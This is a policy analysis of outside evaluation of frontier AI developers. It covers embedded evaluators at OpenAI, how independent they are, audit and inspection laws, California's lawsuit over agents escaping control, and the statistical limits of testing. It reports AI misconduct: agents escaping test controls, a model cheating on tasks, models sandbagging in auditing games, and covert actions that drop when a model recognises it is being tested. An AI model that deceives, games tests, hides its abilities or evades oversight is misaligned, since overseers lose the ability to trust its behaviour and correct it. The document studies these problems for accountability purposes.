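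Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests rather than its models. OpenAI runs evaluations after training to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Transluce will assess how well selected evaluations capture these behaviours. If the evaluations are weak, every assurance OpenAI has based on them would be in doubt, so reviewing them is a good use of a short visit.

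Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. This restriction is awkward because risks from internal use are among the main reasons for putting evaluators inside a company. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee oversees OpenAI and may act on the findings, but the public would not know what they were.

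Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. Infobae reports that Transluce intends to study how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. How a company uses the results may matter more than the quality of the tests, because it can run excellent tests and then ignore the findings.

Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. Its researchers will analyse models' internals to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment, with OpenAI's researchers as the main audience. Mowshowitz welcomes the extra help but thinks it looks much like contract work. That seems right, since the work could make OpenAI's models safer without necessarily giving outsiders a reason to believe they are safe.

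### Measured against the pledge

Transluce, one of the evaluators, provides the clearest evidence that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. It says it will see internal information that outside evaluators have generally not had, but that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". It can ask for more access as the work proceeds, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

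Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She said none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This is a serious gap because messages can show who objected to a decision and what they knew at the time, while documents usually record only the decision.

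OpenAI restricts even Apollo's conversations with its staff. It selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If another employee approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report a problem would therefore have to accept that the company would hear about it, which may discourage the most important witnesses.

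Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI confirms it in writing, in what is called a company statement. This protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that Apollo cannot confirm elsewhere. Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI declines to provide a statement, which discourages refusals because readers will wonder about the reason.

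OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors and help establish good practice. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to obtain statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving assessors "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

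The industry has not agreed on a standard, although several proposals exist. Evaluators published their letter in September, the same month the GovAI paper came out, and METR's plan followed in October. The AI Evaluator Forum had also published AEF-1, a standard on minimum operating conditions for evaluators. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work, which should help readers compare this assessment with others. But AEF-1 is voluntary, so developers do not have to meet its conditions. Altman's pledge set a standard of employee-level access, which the November agreements do not meet.

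A cautious start is still defensible, because OpenAI was giving people from several organisations access to unreleased models and training records, and a leak could do serious harm. In the monitoring review, evaluators had found real faults even under tight restrictions. Mowshowitz considers the four evaluators credible and their investigations valuable, especially since he thinks nobody was forcing OpenAI to act. He objects that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the Accord without mentioning Altman's stronger promise. If the company had called them a first step towards that promise and given a date for the next step, outsiders could hold it to a timetable.

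The agreements are also shorter than the GovAI paper recommends. One lasts four months and the other six weeks, which is longer than the testing windows before most releases, but neither is continuous. Transluce's pilot runs into January 2027, and Apollo did not say when its pilot would begin. The agreements address alignment and monitoring directly, but the permissions and security controls on internal agents appear to get less attention.

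### What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator is independent to the extent that it can publish unfavorable findings without hurting its own interests. That depends on who pays it, who selects it, who can cut material from its report, and who else buys its services.

Payment is the most familiar problem. Transluce avoids it by taking no money from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. This arrangement works only for evaluators with another source of income, and it would be hard to assess every leading developer continuously this way.

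Pooled funding is one proposed solution. Developers would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their size, and a body that none of them controls would choose and pay the evaluators. An evaluator would then not lose its fee for writing a harsh report. But the fund would need the power to compel contributions, since otherwise a developer that disliked a report could stop paying. It would also need the authority to secure access, because even evaluators with guaranteed funding can't do much if a developer denies them access.

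Access can influence evaluators even when they are not paid, as METR and Redwood's admission about their Hugging Face report showed. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the company Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". An evaluator may soften a report for reasons it considers responsible, such as keeping the access it would need to investigate the next accident. Readers would find this harder to detect than a bribe, and the evaluator might not think of it as bias.

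The power to select evaluators strengthens this pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who assesses them, and OpenAI must also approve the individual members of Transluce's team. It can reasonably screen them for security risks, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but a developer that chooses its own evaluators can also avoid those known to be harsh. OpenAI does not seem to have done that here, since METR and Apollo had both already published unwelcome findings about its models. The public would have more reason for confidence if someone else chose the evaluators, or if the developer had to explain each rejection.

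The redaction terms improved after the monitoring review. Apollo Research and Transluce are both allowed to explain how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions, a right that Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Such explanations don't restore the missing evidence, but they help readers judge how much weight to give the rest. If Apollo wrote that redactions had removed the main support for one of its four conclusions, a careful reader would treat that conclusion as one that outsiders couldn't check.

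Transluce can take disagreements about redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it belongs to the board of the foundation connected to OpenAI. An arbitrator from outside OpenAI would be more convincing.

An evaluator's other business can also create conflicts of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that might receive another offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the potential buyer. Apollo's website advertises a product, Watcher, next to its research, so readers of its reports should know whether OpenAI is a customer. Faculty's parent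 company, Accenture, sells technology advice to large businesses and might gain from a close relationship with Anthropic. None of this shows that any of these evaluators has slanted a finding. OpenAI's protocol includes conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". The disclosures would be most useful if they covered the evaluator's parent company and other products as well as the people on the team.

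The proposal to stop evaluators from working at two laboratories at once would reduce the risk of leaks, but it would make evaluators less independent, because an evaluator with only one host would have much more to lose by offending it. Evaluators would also find it harder to compare developers, which is one of the more useful things outsiders can do. METR assessed Anthropic's use of AI in the same month that OpenAI announced its new agreement with METR. A narrower rule could stop individuals from moving directly between rival companies while letting their organisation work at both.

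## What the law lets auditors and regulators demand

The evaluators inside OpenAI see only what OpenAI agrees to show them, and the White House Accord gives nobody a legal right to see more. Legislation can create such a right, but many AI laws don't. Some only require developers to publish information about their models, which leaves outsiders reading the developer's own account. Others require developers to hire an independent auditor, or let a government agency examine a model, so that someone can compare the developer's account with the evidence behind it.

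The table shows the main laws, one voluntary code and one bill as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law | Who must comply | What it requires | Measured against | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Providers of general-purpose models | Answering the Commission's questions and giving it access to the model | The Act's own obligations | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
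| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Outside evaluations of models that pose systemic risks, with exceptions | The risks and limits in the developer's safety framework | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with more duties for large ones | Publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents | The developer's own framework | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety disclosures and incident reports | The developer's own safety plans | January 2027 |
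| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | An annual independent audit | The law's safeguards | 2028 for audits |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Three tiers of frontier developer | Annual audits for large developers; continuous outside assessment for the largest | The developer's framework; for the largest, also whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | About a year after enactment |
| China's generative AI rules | Public services that could influence opinion | A security assessment and a filing with the authorities | Official content and security requirements | August 2023 |
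| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and agencies that use automated hiring tools | An annual bias audit | No pass mark | July 2023 |

### Duties to publish

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Developers of these models must publish frameworks explaining how they manage catastrophic risks if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The law also requires incident reports and protects employees who disclose safety concerns. When a large developer releases a model, it must disclose how far it involved outside evaluators, but the law does not require it to involve any.

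This makes disputes about compliance hard to settle. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog claimed OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and that OpenAI denied it. An auditor could have compared OpenAI's internal records with its published framework, but the law doesn't provide for one. Outsiders had to wait for the state's attorney general to act or trust one side's account.

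The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face breach didn't trigger mandatory reporting, because SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. OpenAI disclosed the breach anyway, but another company might not have to tell the state about a similar one.

New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach, but creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It does not require an annual independent audit.

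Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The European Union also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary. Such summaries can describe millions of documents without revealing whether one of them contained a particular question, so they may not be enough to check the example claim that a developer did not train on the test questions.

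Elon Musk's company xAI has resisted publishing even summaries. In December 2025 it sued to block AB 2013, which it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argued that its datasets are valuable because they are secret. That argument is much weaker against letting an auditor search the data under a confidentiality agreement than it is against publication.

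### Duties to be audited

Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of compliance with its safeguards for frontier AI. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in negotiating the legislation. According to Broadband Breakfast, the journalist Rebecca Kern expects less industry resistance to a federal bill modelled on state laws that the companies helped shape. Their cooperation makes audits more likely to become law, but it is also a reason to examine how demanding those audits are.

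The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, sets out an audit duty in much more detail. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four other members on 23 July 2026. Its lightest duties apply to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. A developer counts as "large" if it also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. For a "very large" developer, those figures rise to $5 billion and $10 billion.

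Every large developer would have to hire a third party each year to check whether the developer had complied with its own safety framework. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and payment could not depend on the result. The auditor would have a right of access to all materials, records, staff, systems and other information "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the developer could require the auditor to work on site and could restrict copying and note-taking.

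This would be much better than the agreements described in the last section. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo Research may interview, whereas an auditor under the bill could demand to speak to anyone whose evidence the audit reasonably needed. But developers and auditors would probably disagree about what an audit needs, and the auditor would still depend on the developer for next year's contract.

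Another weakness of the standard is that a developer could pass by doing very little if its framework promised no more than that. To limit this, the bill would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for frameworks. The strength of the audits would depend heavily on these rules, which nobody has written yet.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It could remove trade secrets, details of its security and anything that might endanger the public, but would have to describe and justify each redaction. The bill is less clear about whether the government would see the unredacted report. Its clauses on audits give the Under Secretary a redacted report, but its general clause on redactions requires the developer to send that official an unredacted copy of whatever it publishes. A regulator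 who saw only the redacted version would find it hard to judge whether the redactions were justified.

Very large developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation" licensed by the Under Secretary. This organisation would continuously assess whether the developer's safeguards were good enough, not only whether the developer had kept its promises. The assessment would cover models the developer uses internally as well as those it releases. The developer could impose only narrowly tailored security rules, and the report would have to describe any serious limit on access.

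The verifier would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The bill has verifiers consider how likely and how large the benefits and risks are, but gives no method for comparing, for example, a faster search for medicines with a small chance of a deadly cyberattack. A verifier impressed by the benefits could therefore accept a great deal of risk.

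However, the bill gives verifiers a strong reason to be careful. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to fall short of the standard. It could defend itself by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This rule would counter the pressure ordinary auditors face to be lenient for fear of losing a client.

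If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to inform the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. Violating an order could cost a developer up to $10 million a day, compared with $1 million a day for breaking the audit rules.

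None of this is law. The bill was sent to two House committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the House could vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). But at the end of November, Trahan was still reworking the bill and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed lapses when a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Trahan's party will then have a majority in both chambers, so she may find it easier to start again.

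The main disagreement is over state laws. The original bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said this was aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, so the bill might have blocked Illinois's audits before they began. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's outline of 19 November would instead let more protective state laws remain in force. The outline would also add audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

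A broader draft from the same two representatives would override, for three years, state laws on how developers build models. Saxena reports that Trahan's office named AB 2013 among those laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, argued on the same panel that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for small businesses. That argument is weaker against frontier audits, because the FRONTIER Act requires audits only once development spending reaches $1 billion.

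Some companies facing audits support them. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed a plan for mandatory third-party safety reviews. A company that already pays for outside assessments has less to lose from a law that requires its rivals to do the same.

Two California bills from 2025 focused on auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers' safety measures, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and a way to report misconduct. Neither bill would have made audits compulsory. SB 813 also risked encouraging developers to choose lenient certifiers, since certification from one would have given them the same legal protection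 as certification from a strict one, unless the state caught the lenient certifier.

Europe's Code of Practice also relies on outside evaluators. Developers can sign it to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. Signatories whose models pose "systemic" risks promise independent evaluations as well as their own. They can skip the independent ones if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

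The code says that evaluators should get "appropriate" access, information and time, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to their access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. On that reading, a developer could meet the lowest standard with black-box access and very little information. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, but can try to show that it does in another way.

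### Powers to inspect

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand the technical documentation that the Act requires, along with any other information it needs to check compliance. The documentation covers how the developer trained the model, how much computing power this took, and where the data came from. This means the Commission doesn't have to rely on evaluators that the developer has chosen.

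Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The office can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or supplying misleading information.

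Article 92 does not mention weights or training data. The phrase about technical means is broad enough that the Commission could ask for white-box access, but a developer could reply that a programming interface is sufficient. For the example claim, the Commission could use Article 91 to ask whether the test questions were in the training data, if it needed the answer to assess compliance. The request would be reasonable if the developer had relied on that test to show that its model was safe. The Commission could fine the developer for a false answer, but it would need other evidence to discover that the answer was false. The public might not find out either, since Article 92 does not require the Commission to publish an evaluation.

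Another part of the AI Act allows greater access to some high-risk systems. A notified body must approve the developer's technical documentation, and it can have full access to the training and test data. If every other reasonable method is insufficient, it can also request the trained model, "including its relevant parameters", which means the weights. These rules do not yet apply, and they mostly concern systems built for specific purposes, such as biometric identification, rather than the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

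China examines training data more directly. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. When the authorities inspect a service, the company must explain the source, size and type of the training data, how people labelled the data, and how the algorithm works. It must also give the inspectors the technical and data support they need.

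The technical requirements issued in 2024 are unusually specific. Assessors must read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They must also test the service with questions it should refuse and questions it should answer. But much of the list of unacceptable content concerns politics, including threats to state power and to "core socialist values". A service can pass because it censors well, so passing is weak evidence that it would not deceive its developer or help someone build a weapon.

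What inspectors find under the sampling rule also depends heavily on what they are looking for. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 items in 10,000 in real training data were disguised copies of test questions. At that rate, a random sample of 4,000 items would contain at least one copy about 80% of the time, but an assessor looking for banned political content would have no reason to notice it.

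In the United States, Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a framework for a National AI Charter Act, which would require AI companies to hold federal charters and renew them every ten years. The government would test high-risk systems in its own isolated facilities before release, and inspectors could order emergency shutdowns. These powers would go well beyond the voluntary testing that the American and British institutes do now, but the proposal is far from becoming law.

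### Whether any law requires proof of training

Aguirre and Millet wanted developers to prove which data and code produced a model, but none of these laws requires this. The strongest would let a Chinese inspector or a European notified body look at the data or the weights, but a developer could still leave a training run undeclared.

The FRONTIER Act could make such an omission harder to hide, because auditors could ask for computing records and interview staff. The Act defines "model weight", but uses the term in its rules on theft and cybersecurity, not in those on auditors' access. An auditor would therefore have to argue that examining the weights was reasonably necessary. That argument might succeed if a framework promised to check a model for hidden objectives. It would be much harder to make for the example claim, because the audits concern catastrophic risk rather than honest advertising.

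Legislators may have good reason not to require proof of training yet. A law that demanded a method nobody could use on a full-size model would either stop development or, more likely, lead developers to submit paperwork that only looked like proof. The law could still require developers to keep the necessary records now, so that the records would be available if better methods were developed.

### New York City's hiring audits

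New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer or employment agency may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor cannot have helped to build or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the company that did. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

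The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 25% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The calculation requires records of the tool's decisions but no access to its internals. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool, though it might then face a discrimination lawsuit.

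For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers, just under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools. The law also covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer can say that a manager makes the final decision and conclude that it needs no audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

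The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. The responsible city department had examined 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied largely on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right place. Job applicants are also unlikely to complain about a tool if nobody has told them it assessed them.

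New York City's experience with Local Law 144 is a serious warning about mandated audits, but frontier AI laws can avoid some of its mistakes. The FRONTIER Act decides who needs an audit mostly by computing power, revenue and spending, which leave less room for interpretation than Local Law 144's test of how much human judgement is involved in hiring. It would also create a public list of registered large developers, so anyone could see whose audit report was missing. A regulator can also watch a handful of companies more easily than thousands of employers. But an audit that only checks a developer against its own promises could easily repeat Local Law 144's other defect, the lack of a minimum standard.

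### What a lawsuit can compel

Governments and private parties can also obtain evidence through the courts, even if no AI law applies. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October 2026 and sued it on 16 November over the Hugging Face breach. The case relies on old, general legal grounds. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance by failing to secure and monitor its tests.

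The state says OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". To prove this, the state will need evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew and when, such as monitoring alerts and internal messages. The embedded evaluators have struggled to get records like these.

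Some of the evidence in the complaint came from OpenAI, which had told the state about more than 80 occasions when agents escaped its control in tests. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are self-reported incidents, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also says the full extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency", which is partly an argument for letting the state investigate further.

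If the case goes ahead, California's rules of civil procedure will let the state question witnesses under oath, request documents, and inspect, copy, test or sample electronically stored information. That information could include weights and training data if they are relevant to the claims. OpenAI could ask the judge to limit a request or keep the material confidential. Logs of the agents' behaviour seem more relevant to this case than the training data, so the state may never ask for the training data.

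Copyright litigation has already given plaintiffs access to training data. When The New York Times and other newspapers sued OpenAI, the company let their experts search its training data on machines it controlled. The newspapers' lawyers told the court in November 2024 that the experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, and that OpenAI's engineers had then erased some of their work, apparently by accident. A lawsuit can therefore give outsiders the access needed to check the example claim, but only if the claim matters to the case. What they find may also remain confidential.

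Besides evidence, California wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the suit would force the company to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The state could argue for a much higher count, but the order to change practices would probably matter more than the penalties.

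OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. It points to the technical and independent reports it published after the breach, and to its stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations yet. If the parties settle, much of the evidence may never become public, but the settlement could require outside audits. The Federal Trade Commission's 2012 settlement with Facebook, for example, required independent assessments of the company's privacy practices every two years for 20 years.

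## What tests of a model cannot establish

An auditor with all the legal powers described in the last section would still have to interpret test results. Better access removes some limits on testing, but others remain even when the auditor has the model's weights and the developer's records.

### Rare failures

If a model safely handles all 10,000 requests in an auditor's test, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At a billion requests a day, that rate would mean 300,000 failures daily. The limit comes from the chance of n clean trials in a row, which is (1 − p)^n if the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent. That chance drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the auditor would need about 3 million clean trials. Most tests are far smaller.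 *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts the usual size at hundreds to thousands of queries.

Engineers use the same reasoning, called zero-failure testing, on mechanical and electrical parts. In its simple form, it assumes that every trial has the same chance of failing, so it holds only for use that resembles the test. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) also considers systems that developers have already tuned to pass. Attackers break the assumption too, because they look for requests that make the model fail instead of sending typical ones.

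Grey-box access helps auditors estimate the risk of rare failures. Jones and colleagues used a model's output probabilities to estimate how likely each query was to produce a harmful answer, even if the model had never given one. They then looked at how the risk of the riskiest query grows with the number of queries. If Q(n) is the level of risk that one query in n exceeds, −log Q(n) shrinks roughly as a power of n, so auditors can extend the trend from a small test to a larger one. For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 1,000. The trend implies about once in 50 for the riskiest query in 100,000.

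Jones and colleagues used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Such forecasts are useful, but a factor of ten is a wide margin when the harm is serious. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same mix as real ones, and that the auditor has already decided which behaviour to look for.

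Estimating the chance of a failure that nobody has thought of requires a different calculation. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees will belong to a new species. The classic estimate, from 1953, is the share of sightings that belong to species seen exactly once. If 12 kinds of failure each appeared exactly once in 10,000 test runs, the chance of the next run revealing a new kind would be about 12 in 10,000.

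A developer who keeps checking this estimate and stops testing as soon as it looks low may stop when it is low only by chance. Li and Hays's team therefore worked out an upper limit that remains valid whenever the developer stops. The basic version requires test tasks drawn at random from real use. An extension allows a different mix of tasks if the tester knows how it differs from real use.

Developers can make tests more realistic by replaying past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which the new model writes the next reply in recent conversations with a released model, and the developer estimates how often the new model will misbehave. After release, the developer checks these predictions against real traffic. The method tests only one reply at a time, so it can miss problems that build up over a long exchange. To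 use it, an outside auditor would need the developer's conversation logs, which is a form of outside-the-box access.

An auditor with access to all the training data can search every item, which removes the sampling limit. For the example claim, finding no copies of test questions in a random sample of 10,000 training items would not rule out a rate of up to 3 copies per 10,000. That is close to the rate at which Spiesberger and colleagues' artificial duplicates raised a model's score. The sampling limit remains when testing the model itself, because nobody can try every possible input.

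### Abilities the tester fails to bring out

If a model fails a hacking test, it may be unable to hack, or the tester may have set the model up badly. Bringing out a model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation, depends on the tester's tools and budget, so a low score may reflect those as well as the model. A high score can also be hard to interpret, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks.

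A model might also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at AISI, tested whether auditors could detect this. They used an auditing game, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it. The first team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose under certain conditions, while the other three did not. The team also gave models harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, to make detection harder.

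The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three that were not sandbagging. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models, and classified two of the five correctly, still below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

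Training was much better at recovering the hidden ability than at identifying which models were sandbagging. After training on a single correct answer to a question from the same test, every sandbagging model performed at its full level. But some models that were not sandbagging also improved, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This may not matter to an auditor who only needs to know how dangerous a model could be, because the auditor can train the model first and then measure what it can do.

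Access to fine-tuning therefore removes much of this limit, at least for tests with clear right answers. But fine-tuning restored the hidden ability only when the training example came from the same task, and training the models not to refuse did not restore it. An auditor might have no correct example to use if a model's abilities exceeded those of human experts. Taylor and colleagues also caution that their models may have been easier to restore than a model that had developed its own reasons for underperforming. With only ten models across a practice round and the final game, they could not estimate how often auditors would succeed in general.

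### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, could behave well only during tests. More queries cannot solve this problem, because such a model could pass any number of tests.

In the best-known measurement, published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tested models for "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that training against covert actions cut their rate in the o3 model from 13% to 0.4% across more than 180 test environments. However, the trained model also recognised tests more often.

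To find out whether o3's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour, the researchers edited its reasoning. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that removing reasoning about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. So some of the model's good behaviour in the tests depended on its belief that it was being tested. In conversations that resembled real use, the training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the reduction is not directly comparable with the one in the tests, but OpenAI names awareness of testing as one possible reason it was smaller.

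Newer models are better at spotting tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing, and the newest model from each of the three closed developers did best in its family. These scores measure how well models recognise tests when asked, but not how often they consider unprompted whether something is a test, or whether they act differently as a result.

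*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found, in a study of 37 open models, that recognising a test and behaving differently in it do not always go together. What a model takes the test to be about also matters, so *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that testers should report the different ways models interpret a test, instead of one overall rate of awareness.

A study by two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, supports that argument and complicates the usual worry. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), they compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases, compared with 5% to 24%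 of the real ones.

The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the gap. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, and so had reason to ignore the warning, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time. Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that they could only approximately match test cases with real ones. Still, an auditor cannot assume that a model does worse in real use than in tests and lower its score accordingly.

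Limited evidence suggests that telling Anthropic's latest models they are being tested improves their behaviour more than it did for earlier models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an easy opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line reduced the previous version's cheating only from 57% to 53%. Peralice did the work in a couple of days, reported this comparison for just one task, and calls the findings very tentative.

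Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Mythos 5.2 in its own investigation. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the model's system card, which reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because a reader who knows only that 43% of the transcripts are affected cannot tell how far to trust the results.

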